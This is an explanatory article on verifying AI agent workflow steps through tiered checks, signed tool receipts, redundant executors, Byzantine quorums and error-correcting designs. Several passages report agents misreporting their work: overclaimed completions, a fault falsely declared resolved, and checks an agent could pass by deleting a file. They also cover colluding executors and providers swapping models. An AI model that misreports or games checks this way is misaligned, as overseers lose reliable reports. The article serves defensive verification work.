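# Verifying the steps of AI agent workflows with tiered checks, redundant executors and quorums

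## What it means to verify a step in an agent workflow

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying a database or sending a message, and carries them out through software tools. Developers often arrange agents in workflows, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Verifying a step means deciding whether to accept its output before later steps use it. Verification methods borrow from cryptography and from distributed computing, which has long dealt with getting reliable results from faulty or malicious machines. Language models add another difficulty because their output often has no single right form and may differ when a step is run again.

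An agent workflow is usually described as a workflow graph, a set of steps (nodes) joined by dependencies, in which a node starts only when the nodes before it are complete. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracted graphs of this general kind from four common agent frameworks. A node can be a model call, a tool call, a branching point or a human approval. The software inspects the graph before anything runs and finds dead ends, or routes to a sensitive tool that bypass human approval. It does not check whether any output is true.

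Suppose a small company uses an agent workflow to close its books for the month. An *extract* node reads scanned invoices and a bank file and produces a table of amounts. A *reconcile* node matches payments to invoices and posts any difference to the company's ledger. A *report* node writes a summary for the finance director. If the extract agent misreads a $1,480 invoice as $1,840, the reconcile agent finds the customer's payment $360 short and posts the difference as a debt, and the report says the customer owes money. The reconcile and report agents both worked correctly on the data they received.

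The executor is the agent or service that carries out a node's task. The verifier is the program, panel of executors or judges, or person that decides whether the output is acceptable. An orchestrator, the software that holds the graph, acts on the verdict and starts the next node. In the example, a program could compare each extracted total with the sum of the invoice's line items, and the orchestrator would send the table to the reconcile agent only if the check passed.

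Many systems have no such separation. According to *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a step in the most widely used frameworks ends when the agent's own output states that it has finished. The paper cites an agent harness that DeepSeek published in August 2026, whose documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration". It proposes instead a gate whose code the agent cannot change and which checks the work itself without seeing the agent's account of it. If the judge is a language model, withholding that account keeps a persuasive summary from swaying it.

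### Why a check at the end is weak

If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses the same calculation to get 90.4% for 10 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. Small gains in accuracy per step therefore matter a great deal, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) explains. If each step has accuracy p, the chance that every step succeeds falls to s after ln s / ln p steps. That chance drops below 50% at 69 steps when accuracy is 99%, and at 693 steps when it is 99.9%.

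Checking each step reduces how often errors pass to the next one. If one step in a hundred goes wrong, a check catches nine in ten of those errors, and a rerun repairs what the check catches, then roughly one step in a thousand still passes on a hidden error. A 100-step workflow then comes out right about 90% of the time.

These figures illustrate the problem but are not reliable forecasts, because real errors are not independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measured ten models on tasks of increasing length. The formula predicted 33.0% success on long tasks for Qwen3 30B, but the actual rate was 22.2%. Across all ten models, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, from which the formula gives about 34% on long ones, but the actual average was 50.5%. Success can fall below the prediction because an agent that has formed a wrong hypothesis tends to keep it, which makes its later steps worse than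 its early ones. It can exceed the prediction when errors cluster in some runs, which leaves more of the others free of errors.

A failure at the end of a run also reveals little about its cause. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from their main collection, that fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom appeared a further 67% of the run later. In 72% of all 95 runs, before the failure, the record contained information that contradicted the error, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The study does not measure agreement between human annotators, but in 59% of the 88 runs the model's answer was within one step of the step a human had marked as decisive.

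Models are poor at identifying which step caused a run to fail. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave models the transcripts of failed runs and asked for the step responsible. The best accuracy was 52% on runs averaging 9 steps and 39% on runs averaging 29. Problems with the answer key may partly explain the low scores. The longer runs come from a set of 58 that Wang and colleagues also scanned. In 25 of the 58, a content filter had stopped the system, and the surrounding script had then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

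Knowing which step was faulty may not be enough to undo it either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or task description that the restored agent would have followed again. In the bookkeeping example, restoring the agent would also leave the false $360 debt in the ledger.

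Some steps need more checking than others. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026), a proposal for research agents, counts a step as consequential if its output changes a later input, determines whether an experiment goes ahead, or contributes to an experimental claim. Its verifier checks the output of a consequential step against the available evidence, and separately against what the next step needs, because an accurate output can still omit something essential.

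### Four claims behind the word "verified"

People use "verified" for at least four different claims about a step, and evidence for one of them can leave the others open.

| Claim | In the example | Checks that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution: the step ran | The extract agent opened the invoice file | A signed receipt from the software that ran the tool |
| Provenance: it ran with the declared model and input | The model the company pays for read this month's invoices | Secure hardware, a cryptographic proof, or a statistical audit of the replies |
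| Correctness: its output is right | The invoice is for $1,480 | Recomputation, tests, comparison with sources, agreement among executors, human judgement |
| Effect: the outside world changed as reported | The ledger holds one new entry for the right amount | A separate look at the ledger |

Several of these checks rely on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that matches a given string. So an executor that publishes the hash of its table can't swap the table later without being detected. But the hash doesn't show whether the table is right, since the table with $1,840 in it has just as valid a hash as the table with $1,480. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) is a design in which each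 node must supply "Proof-of-Progress" before the workflow moves on. It has three tiers of checks: a hash or proof for output that is the same on every run, agreement among several executors for other output, and a human decision where neither works. Ruan and Zhang rate a hash check's chance of catching well-formed output with the wrong meaning at about zero.

A digital signature also identifies the signer. The signer combines the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's owner signed exactly that file. *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks* (2026) separates checking signatures from checking meaning. An agent about to reuse someone else's workflow first checks the signatures on records of earlier runs, then compares the step it is about to take with what those records show.

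A Merkle root is a single string that commits its owner to a large set of records. Software computes it by hashing every record, then repeatedly hashing the hashes in pairs until one remains. The owner can later prove that a given record was among 1,000 by supplying the record and ten other hashes. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the company serving a model must publish a Merkle root over traces of the model's internal activity before the customer chooses which traces to inspect, so the company cannot tailor them to the inspection.

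A hash chain is a simpler way to protect logs. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so an edit in the middle breaks the next link. Bhardwaj and colleagues note two gaps. The last entry, which holds the final verdict, has no later entry to protect it. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every link, and this goes undetected unless a copy of the latest hash is stored where they can't change it.

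#### Execution and provenance

An agent's own report is weak evidence that a step ran. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 20,574 coding-agent sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a remedy in which the language model only requests a tool call, and the surrounding software performs it and issues a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The receipt is authenticated with a key that the model does not have, so the model cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that never took place. But it can still cite a genuine receipt for a conclusion that the evidence does not support, a limit that *Actions with Receipts* (2026) states for its own scheme.

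Provenance matters because most users reach models through a provider's servers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that a provider might save money by serving a degraded version of the declared model, substituting a cheaper one, or switching between models from one request to the next. One defence is a secure processor that signs an attestation (a statement of which program ran) together with a hash of the program's input and output. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this to the safety filters around an agent. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one such processor technology, warns that attestation does not show that the code is correct or that nobody compromised it after it started.

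Another route is cryptographic. *NanoZK* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that a computation followed the rules without revealing the private data, in this case the model's weights. The proof ties the output to a particular set of weights and a particular input, so a cheaper model or a stock answer fails the check. Both routes need the provider's cooperation. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an outside audit that works without it, using only the returned text, but the result is statistical evidence rather than proof. A provider's plain signature is weaker evidence of which model ran than any of these methods. *AEX* (2026), a signing scheme for model services, explicitly does not claim to prove which exact weights were used or that the output is factually correct, and a dishonest provider can sign a false statement.

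#### Correctness and effect

When a task has one exact answer, such as the sum of a column, a verifier can check the result by recomputing it. For most work that agents do, it has to rely on a test or a judgement instead. *GraphFlow* (2026) formally proves properties of workflows, but when a step's result comes from an AI, a person or an outside system, it records that result as an assumption rather than proving it.

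A recorded pass shows that a check returned a verdict, but the verdict's reliability still has to be measured, because even a mechanical check can pass without testing what it should. Bhardwaj and colleagues searched their own catalogue of checks for ones that pass when the thing under test is missing, so that an agent could succeed by deleting the file. They found 47, all in code that had already passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for sources on its own list and so missed citations from any other source. After repairs, the checks wrongly accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged outputs, but they then missed a new family of defects 23.3% of the time.

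A tool's effects need to be checked separately from its reply, because the reply may not match what the tool did. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes requests that time out after the server has already acted, and writes that succeed only in part. An agent that gets no reply from the ledger and tries again may post the $360 twice. The paper's remedy is to check the outside system with a read-only query before any retry. For an invoice, the program confirms that the row exists and that its number and amount match, since checking only that the row exists would pass a half-finished write. The result may also be "unknown", because some databases show a change only after a delay.

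The result of a check can also depend on when it runs. In a stress test, *Incident-Arena* (2026) had a hidden process bring back a database fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved after a test write happened to succeed between recurrences. Checks on the final state of the database rejected all 11 reports.

### Several executors, and the mistakes they share

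When no program can check whether an answer is correct, a system can give the same task to several executors and accept an answer that enough of them return. The number of executors is the redundancy factor, k, and the number of matching answers required is the consensus threshold, t. With k = 3 and t = 2, the company would have three agents read each invoice and accept an amount that at least two of them report.

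Most of the terms for what can go wrong come from distributed computing. In a crash fault, a participant stops and sends nothing more. In a Byzantine fault, a participant may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different parties. A quorum is a group large enough for its agreement to count as a decision; its size depends on f, the number of faulty participants the system must withstand. Collusion means that two or more participants agree to submit or approve the same wrong result. In a Sybil attack, one party registers under many false identities so that it can control an apparent majority. Some systems require each participant to lock up a deposit, called a stake, and confiscate part of it when they detect misconduct, which is known as slashing. Requiring a stake for every identity also makes a Sybil attack expensive.

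Error correlation (ρ) measures how strongly executors tend to err on the same tasks, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). If three executors each err independently on 10% of invoices, at least two err on the same invoice 2.8% of the time. At ρ = 1 the figure is 10%, the same as for a single executor, so the second and third add only cost.

Agents can make the same mistake without colluding. Three agents can all misread a smudged amount as $1,840 because they see the same scan or run on models with similar training. In a test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared evidence can also cause shared errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction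 Market Resolution* (2026) had three models, each about 82% accurate, vote on how real events had turned out. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been about 91% accurate. It was 82.93% accurate, and the models typically failed together because the retrieved evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading for all three.

A program that only counts votes can't distinguish two agents that misread a smudge on an invoice from two that colluded to inflate it, because both cases produce two votes for $1,840 and one for $1,480. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that majority voting counts final answers without inspecting the reasoning behind them. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) adds that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes independent failures, which is an unsafe assumption for language models. Strictly, the classical guarantee holds as long as no more than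 f participants are faulty, whatever the reason. But designers rely on independence to expect the number of faults to stay that low, and a single misleading scan can cause more than f agents to fail at once.

Honest mistakes and collusion can produce the same vote tally, but they need different remedies. Executors built on different models, or working from different evidence, are less likely to share an honest mistake, but colluders can run different models and still agree on a lie. Stakes deter a party that weighs the gain from cheating against the loss of its deposit. They don't prevent an executor from misreading a smudged digit, and a scheme that slashes the deposit of whoever departs from the majority would penalize the executor that correctly read $1,480.

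## What theory says about quorums and about redundancy in a graph

The number of executors a step needs depends on how many may be wrong at once and on who counts their answers. Computer scientists worked out the counting rules for ordinary machines, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. The rules apply to agents only under conditions that agents often fail to meet.

### Voting with a trusted counter

Suppose at most f executors return a wrong answer, whether through malice or by accident, and the company's own orchestrator counts the answers honestly. With f + 1 executors, at least one is right, so if all the answers match, they are correct. If they don't match, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. With 2f + 1 executors, at least f + 1 are right and at most f can give the same wrong answer, so any answer with f + 1 votes is correct. A 2-of-3 panel is this rule with f =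 1.

*ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT Execution* (Wood, Singh and colleagues, 2011) describes how a system can save money by running only f + 1 replicas (copies of the same program on different machines) in normal operation and starting more after a failure. For the company, two agents would read each invoice, and a third would read it only if the first two disagreed. If each agent misreads 10% of invoices independently, at least one errs on 19% of them, so the average is at most 2.19 readings per invoice instead of 3. Disputed invoices take longer because the third reading starts only after the first two have finished.

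Both rules compare outputs, so correct executors must produce identical ones. Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić (2016), in *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication*, note that the standard form of replication "inherently requires the application to be deterministic". Three agents can all return 1480 for an invoice total, but three good summaries for the finance director will almost never match word for word, so comparing their hashes would give no majority. A program can strip out spaces and currency signs before counting, but deciding whether two paragraphs mean the same thing requires a judge, which can also make mistakes.

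### Voting without one

If the agents belong to different firms and have no orchestrator that they all trust, each has to learn the others' readings by message and do its own count. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) studied this problem in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. In their setup, each of n processors holds a private value, and up to f of them are faulty and may send different values to different recipients. The honest processors must all end up with the same list of values, which must include each honest processor's true value. The paper proves that this is possible only if n is at least 3f + 1, and always possible in that case, so it takes four processors to tolerate one faulty one. In a later note on the paper, Lamport wrote that people had generally assumed three were enough.

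Three agents are too few to tolerate one dishonest agent. Suppose A and B are honest and C is not. C tells A that it read $1,480 and tells B that it read $1,840. When A and B compare notes, A cannot tell whether C lied to B or B is misreporting what C said. Since C might be honest, A must record the $1,480 that C sent. By the same reasoning, B must record $1,840, so the two honest agents' lists differ. No number of further message rounds helps. For larger f, the proof replaces A, B and C with three groups of up to f processors each.

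A fourth agent, D, solves the problem. Each agent passes on what it heard from C, so A, B and D all hold the same three reports of C's value. They record the majority value, or a blank if there is no majority, so their lists agree no matter what C sends. If D is faulty and C is honest, A receives C's value from both C and B, which outvotes anything D reports. With f faults, the general algorithm takes f + 1 rounds of messages. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) recasts the problem as one about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a battle plan by messenger. With unsigned messages, a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

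Later protocols apply the same arithmetic to quorums. They have 3f + 1 participants, at most f of them faulty, and every decision requires a quorum of 2f + 1 votes. Any two quorums share at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 participants, so at least one participant in both is honest. An honest participant votes for only one result at each step, so two quorums can never approve different results at the same step. With f = 1, there are four participants and quorums of three, and any two quorums share at least two members. The 1980 proof already contains a version of this argument, with sets of more than (n + f)/2 members that overlap in more than f.

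Signatures reduce the number of processors needed. If C has to sign its readings, B can show A the signed message and expose the contradiction. Pease and colleagues showed that with unforgeable signatures the honest processors can agree on a common list however many of the others are faulty, provided messages arrive promptly. Lamport's note gives 2f + 1 as the requirement with signatures, perhaps because a majority vote over the agreed list still needs an honest majority.

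### Slow messages and timeouts

On the internet, a participant that doesn't answer may have crashed or may only be slow. The FLP theorem (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) states that if message delays have no limit and even one participant may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the others ever reach a decision, because some order of message arrivals can always keep them undecided. A protocol that avoids this by giving up on late messages may decide without a vote that would have changed the result. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1984) studies a middle case, in which delays have a limit but the participants don't know it, or the limit holds only after some unknown time.

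Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed a protocol in which delays can prevent a decision but cannot make two honest replicas decide differently. It uses 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones, which they give as the minimum for an asynchronous network. The system must be able to proceed after hearing from n − f of its n replicas, because the f faulty ones may never answer. But the f that haven't answered may only be slow, in which case f of those that did answer may be faulty. The n − 2f honest answers must still outnumber the f faulty ones, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

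One replica, the primary, gives each request a sequence number and sends both to the others. Each replica that accepts the proposal sends a matching message to all the rest. Once a replica holds 2f + 1 matching messages, counting the primary's proposal, the overlap argument guarantees that no other request can take the same number under this primary. A second exchange of 2f + 1 messages preserves the order even if the primary changes. The replicas then carry out the request, and the client accepts a result when f + 1 of them return it. If a request stalls, the replicas time out and move to a new primary, doubling the timeout each time a change fails.

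Castro and Liskov built a file server this way and found it only 3% slower than a standard one without replication, although their software did not yet include the change of primary. The design still needs four servers to do the work of one if it is to withstand one fault. This is much more expensive when each server is an agent making model calls.

Every vote in a workflow therefore needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the deadline passes. An orchestrator that has received two conflicting readings of an invoice can't determine whether the third will arrive. It can wait, ask another executor or escalate to a person, but it can't safely pick one of the two, because anyone able to delay a message could then influence the outcome.

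### Separating agreement from execution

In Castro and Liskov's design, every replica both votes on the order of requests and carries them out. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) gives the two jobs to separate groups. Agreeing on the order still takes 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f faulty ones. Once they have signed a certificate fixing the order, 2g + 1 executors can mask g faulty ones, because g + 1 matching replies must include one from a correct executor. The agreement machines run generic software, while each executor needs the application and more processing and storage. This difference is probably larger with agents, since an agreement machine only compares and signs short messages. To tolerate one fault in each group, a system would need four agreement machines and three agents.

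A 2-of-3 panel is therefore consistent with the 3f + 1 rule, because it relies on whoever counts the votes to report the result correctly. Yin and colleagues raise this difficulty when they ask, "Who votes on the voters?" If the company counts the votes on its own computer, a faulty count misleads only the company, which already depends on that computer. A coordinator that belongs to someone else can announce any result, even if all three executors are honest. A shared ledger spreads the counting over many machines, but typically more than two-thirds of them must be honest.

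Extra executors also make leaks more likely. An attacker has to control two of the three agents to change an accepted invoice total, but only the weakest one to copy the bank file. Yin and colleagues therefore place filtering machines between the executors and the outside world to block replies that lack enough matching votes. With this filter, their prototype ran 16% slower on a file-system benchmark than an earlier fault-tolerant system.

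### What agreement leaves open

These theorems are about agreement among machines that should produce the same output. In the 1980 paper, a processor is honest if it reports its private value truthfully, whatever that value is. An agent that misreads $1,480 as $1,840 and reports $1,840 to the others is honest in this sense, and four such agents would agree on the wrong amount.

Castro and Liskov faced a small version of this problem. Their file server records when each file last changed, and the replicas' clocks differ slightly. The primary proposes a time and the other replicas adopt it, which keeps the copies identical. But a faulty primary could propose the same wrong time to everyone, so the replicas also need a fixed rule for rejecting bad values. Where that isn't enough, they can each propose a time and take the median. Prose has no median, but a workflow could still have one agent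 write a summary and the others adopt its exact text. This settles which text the next node receives. Ensuring that the text is good would still require a rule for rejecting bad ones, and nobody has a reliable deterministic rule for prose.

The theorems can cover whether an answer is correct if a designer counts every wrong answer as a fault. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) does this by including agents that follow the protocol but make mistakes among its Byzantine agents. A vote then gives the correct answer as long as no more than f agents are wrong, but the theorems don't give the probability of meeting that condition.

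To keep the number of faults within the limit, designers rely on machines failing independently. Castro and Liskov try to ensure this by giving each machine different software, passwords and administrators. Even full independence may not be enough for agents. If four agents each err independently on 10% of tasks, two or more will err on the same task 5.2% of the time, which exceeds the one fault that a design for f = 1 tolerates. Four servers that each fail independently one time in a thousand would exceed that limit about six times in a million.

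Lee and colleagues also do without a central counter. Each agent uses its own model to score its neighbours' answers, discards up to F of the lowest-scoring ones and revises its own answer in light of the rest. They assume that no reliable agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours. If the network is also connected densely enough, a condition they call (F + 1)-robustness, each agent always keeps at least one neighbour's answer and the network does not break into isolated groups. Every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantee applies to scores, which a language model assigns, so a persuasive wrong answer can survive the filter.

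The guarantees also assume that honest participants follow the protocol exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of language-model agents often failed to agree on a number even when all were honest, mostly because they ran out of rounds. A system that needs the classical guarantees should run the protocol in ordinary software and use the models only to supply the values.

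### From one vote to a whole graph

A workflow may repeat the vote at every node, so the next question is how much redundancy a larger graph needs. The mathematician John von Neumann studied the same question for circuits in lectures that he gave in 1952 and published in 1956: von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His basic component, the majority organ, takes three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them carry. It malfunctions with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong if a working organ receives a wrong majority or a malfunctioning organ reverses a right one, which happens with probability

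ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Feeding this result through further layers of voting brings the error to a steady level, which is roughly 10% if ε is 8%. If ε is one-sixth or more, the error climbs to one-half and the output carries no information. The final output is never more reliable than the last organ, which in an agent panel is the vote counter.

The formula assumes that the inputs are independent. If they aren't, von Neumann's bound on the output error is ε + 3η, which is higher than the input error, so repeated voting is not guaranteed to control errors. To preserve independence, his first construction triples everything that comes before each vote. The number of organs grows as about 3 to the power of the number of layers, reaching some 59,000 for ten layers, and von Neumann called the procedure impractical. A workflow with a trusted orchestrator avoids this growth by storing each accepted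 result once and giving the same copy to every executor of the next node. Each node then needs k runs, but if a vote accepts a wrong result, all the executors of the next node start from it.

Von Neumann's second method, multiplexing, carries each value on a large bundle of lines and reads it from the great majority of them. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the lines and takes the majority of each group of three. The shuffling separates lines that come from the same source, so their shared errors don't enter the same vote. If 20% of the lines are wrong, successive stages built from perfect components reduce this to 10.4%, then 3.0%, then 0.3%. Such stages are needed because information stored anywhere in a noisy computer decays unless something actively maintains it (Gács, 1986).

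*Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays* (Gacs, 1989) summarizes the result that a circuit of N perfect components can be replaced by a reliable circuit with on the order of N log N unreliable ones. The redundancy per component therefore grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size. Mathematicians later proved that this logarithmic factor is unavoidable for some functions, such as determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

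The same growth appears in a workflow with a perfect vote counter. Suppose the company wants all 50 nodes to be right in 99% of runs. Each node may then fail with a probability of at most 1 − 0.99^(1/50), or about 2 in 10,000. The table assumes that every executor is right 90% of the time, that errors are independent and, as the worst case, that all wrong answers to a task match.

| Executors per node | Nodes with a wrong majority, per 10,000 | Chance that all 50 nodes are right | Executor runs |
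|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 3 | 280 | 24% | 150 |
| 5 | 86 | 65% | 250 |
| 7 | 27 | 87% | 350 |
| 9 | 8.9 | 95.6% | 450 |
| 11 | 3.0 | 98.5% | 550 |
| 13 | 1.0 | 99.5% | 650 |

The 50-node workflow needs 13 votes per node to meet the target, since 11 are too few. A 500-node workflow would need 17 votes per node and a 5,000-node workflow 21, so increasing the number of nodes tenfold requires only four more votes per node. The accuracy of each executor matters more than the number of nodes or votes. If each executor were right 99% of the time, five votes per node would be enough for the 50-node workflow.

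The number of nodes is partly a choice, but splitting a task more finely adds handoffs. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a mathematical model of multi-agent systems in which each handoff requires work to write a summary and loses information in it. The model weighs these drawbacks against the errors that a single agent makes as its context grows. In the model, splitting the task helps only when those errors do more harm than the handoffs.

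The same paper rejects the table's assumption of independence. It treats parallel calls to one model as independent only after fixing a shared condition, such as the step's difficulty. As an invented example, suppose 1% of nodes contain a trap on which each executor errs 60% of the time, and executors do slightly better elsewhere, so that average accuracy is still 90%. A panel of thirteen then gets 77% of the trapped nodes wrong, and the whole workflow succeeds 68% of the time instead of the 99.5% expected under independence. Adding executors makes this slightly worse, because the chance that the majority fails on each trapped node approaches certainty and the workflow's success rate falls towards 60.5%.

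A wide voting margin doesn't rule out a shared error. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, points out that workers who inherit the same wrong source can produce a lopsided vote for the same mistake, so a rule that escalates only split votes, meaning that it sends them to a more expensive check, would miss it. A separate verifier may miss it too. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a verifier that depends on the same failing tool as the step it checks. The system can't observe the tool's condition directly and has to infer it from a noisy count of mismatches.

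Kurni also examines how much a group leader must report upwards to preserve the majority. Suppose nine agents work in three groups of three, and each leader reports only the group's verdict. Four wrong votes can then defeat five right ones if two groups have two wrong votes each. If each agent errs independently on 10% of tasks, the nested vote fails on 0.23% of tasks, while a single count of all nine votes fails on 0.09%. If leaders instead report the number of votes for each answer, the result is the same as a single count.

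### Agent verification as an error-correcting code

Running the same task thirteen times is an inefficient form of redundancy. Engineers who send data over unreliable channels usually add checks that each cover several bits, rather than repeating every bit, and the receiver uses these checks to recover missing bits. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) applies the theory of low-density parity-check codes, which work this way, to agents that verify each other's work.

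In this model, a task consists of yes-or-no subclaims, such as "step 3 of this proof is valid". Some agents each judge one subclaim. Others test a small group of subclaims together, usually with a check that passes only if every subclaim in the group is right. An agent may abstain, a group check may time out, and a message may get lost or arrive in a format that the recipient can't use. By assumption, each of these failures produces a blank and never a wrong verdict.

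The paper's example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an algebra error in step 3. The agents assigned to steps 1 and 2 report that those steps are valid, and the agents for steps 3 and 4 abstain. A group check on steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 must be valid. A second group check, on steps 1, 2 and 3, fails. Since steps 1 and 2 are valid, the error must be in step 3. A third group check, on steps 2, 3 and 4, times out. The system finds the error without a result from that check or from the agent for step 3.

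A single further failure can prevent this. If the check on steps 1 to 3 also times out, no working check covers step 3. If the agent for step 2 also abstains, the failed check doesn't show which of two steps is at fault. If the verdict is lost on its way to the agent for step 3, that agent gets no report of the flaw. The remedies are, in order, another verifier, a different grouping of steps and a more dependable message format. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that no single measure of noise can replace the separate failure rates, so in practice adding agents that propose answers can't make up for a broken verifier.

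A passing group check is more informative than a failing one. Suppose a check covers three steps, each step is valid 95% of the time, and agents abstain on 10% of steps. If a step is valid, the check passes and clears it whenever the other two are also valid, which happens 90% of the time. If the step is flawed, the check can identify it only when the other two are valid and their agents have reported them valid, which happens 73% of the time.

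For very large graphs, the theory predicts the share of subclaims that stay unresolved, and this share can jump at a threshold. In the simplest case, taken from the original codes, each check shows whether the number of true subclaims in its group is odd or even. Suppose each subclaim belongs to three checks, each check covers six subclaims, and the only failure is abstention, at rate ε. If a share p of messages is blank in one round, the share in the next is ε(1 − (1 − p)⁵)². The threshold is near ε = 43%. At 40%, repeated rounds bring the share of blank messages to zero, and every subclaim gets a verdict. At 45%, about 32% of subclaims stay unresolved however many rounds are run.

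When checks pass only if the whole group is right, some subclaims usually stay unresolved even if every verifier works. But for any achievable level of unresolved subclaims, each kind of failure still has a highest tolerable rate. In graphs of realistic size, small clusters of subclaims can also stay unresolved because no check can resolve any of their members. Designers can remove all such clusters up to a chosen size by adding checks that separate their members, provided the added checks work.

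The model suits proof checkers and test runners, which rarely give a wrong verdict but may give no verdict at all. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik state that it leaves out confident errors and correlated failures. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that misreads an amount as $1,840 and is sure of it. The model also requires that paths from a step rarely loop back to it within a few links. Heavily connected hubs break this condition, and a ledger that most steps in a workflow read from and write to is such a hub.

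## Evidence from volunteer computing and replicated data processing

Volunteer computing projects run scientific calculations on the public's idle home computers. Nobody on a project has inspected these machines, so the projects had to check the work of untrusted executors long before language-model agents existed. The best-known project, SETI@home, searched radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial technology. It used BOINC, a platform with about 30 projects and 700,000 active devices when Anderson (2019) described it in *BOINC*.

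A BOINC server can send each job to two unrelated computers and accept the result if their outputs agree. If they disagree, it sends the job to a third computer and keeps adding computers until enough outputs match or it reaches a limit. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) describes the same procedure. The Einstein@Home server sends copies of a job to machines with different owners, and if one misses its deadline, the server sends another copy to someone else. The project assumes that any volunteer's machine may fail or return falsified results and trusts only its own servers, which count matching outputs as votes.

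*SETI@home* (2025), an account of how the project processed its data, gives several causes of wrong results. Some machines overheated because their owners ran them above their rated speed, and some versions of the software had bugs. Projects award volunteers a score, called credit, for completed work, and some volunteers hacked the program to earn credit for jobs they had not done.

BOINC grants credit only for validated results, which stops most faked results from earning credit but doesn't work when the answer is easy to guess. For example, if a project tests numbers for primality and nearly all of them are not prime, a cheater can report "not prime" every time and usually match an honest computer given the same job. Anderson proposes making the program return extra output that depends on intermediate steps of the calculation. An agent that reviews invoices could take the same shortcut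 by always reporting "no error found", and the company could ask it to return the sum of the line items along with its verdict.

### Honest machines that disagree

Two computers that are working correctly can return different results for the same job. Processors and math libraries differ in how they round numbers, and these differences accumulate over a long calculation. SETI@home therefore treated two results as matching if they differed by less than a set tolerance. BOINC lets each project supply its own program for comparing results.

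Comparing results within a tolerance fails for many physical simulations, because a tiny rounding difference grows until the final results no longer resemble each other. For these, BOINC offers homogeneous redundancy. The server groups computers by operating system and processor maker, or more finely by processor model, so that all computers in a class compute identical results. After sending one copy of a job to a computer, it sends the other copies only to computers in the same class. A related option restricts all copies to the same version of the program.

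Homogeneous redundancy makes honest results comparable, but if every machine in a class has the same bug, they all return the same wrong answer. Agent designers face the same tradeoff, since executors that run the same model with the same prompt and settings produce outputs that are easier to compare but are more likely to share mistakes.

### Measured error rates

*Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* (Kondo, Araujo and colleagues, 2006) measured how often volunteers' machines produced errors. The researchers ran a BOINC application on about 4,400 machines for three months and analysed the roughly 600 that had contributed more than a week of computing. The application recorded how much processor time was available and uploaded a file every ten minutes. A program then checked each file's format and whether its values were physically possible.

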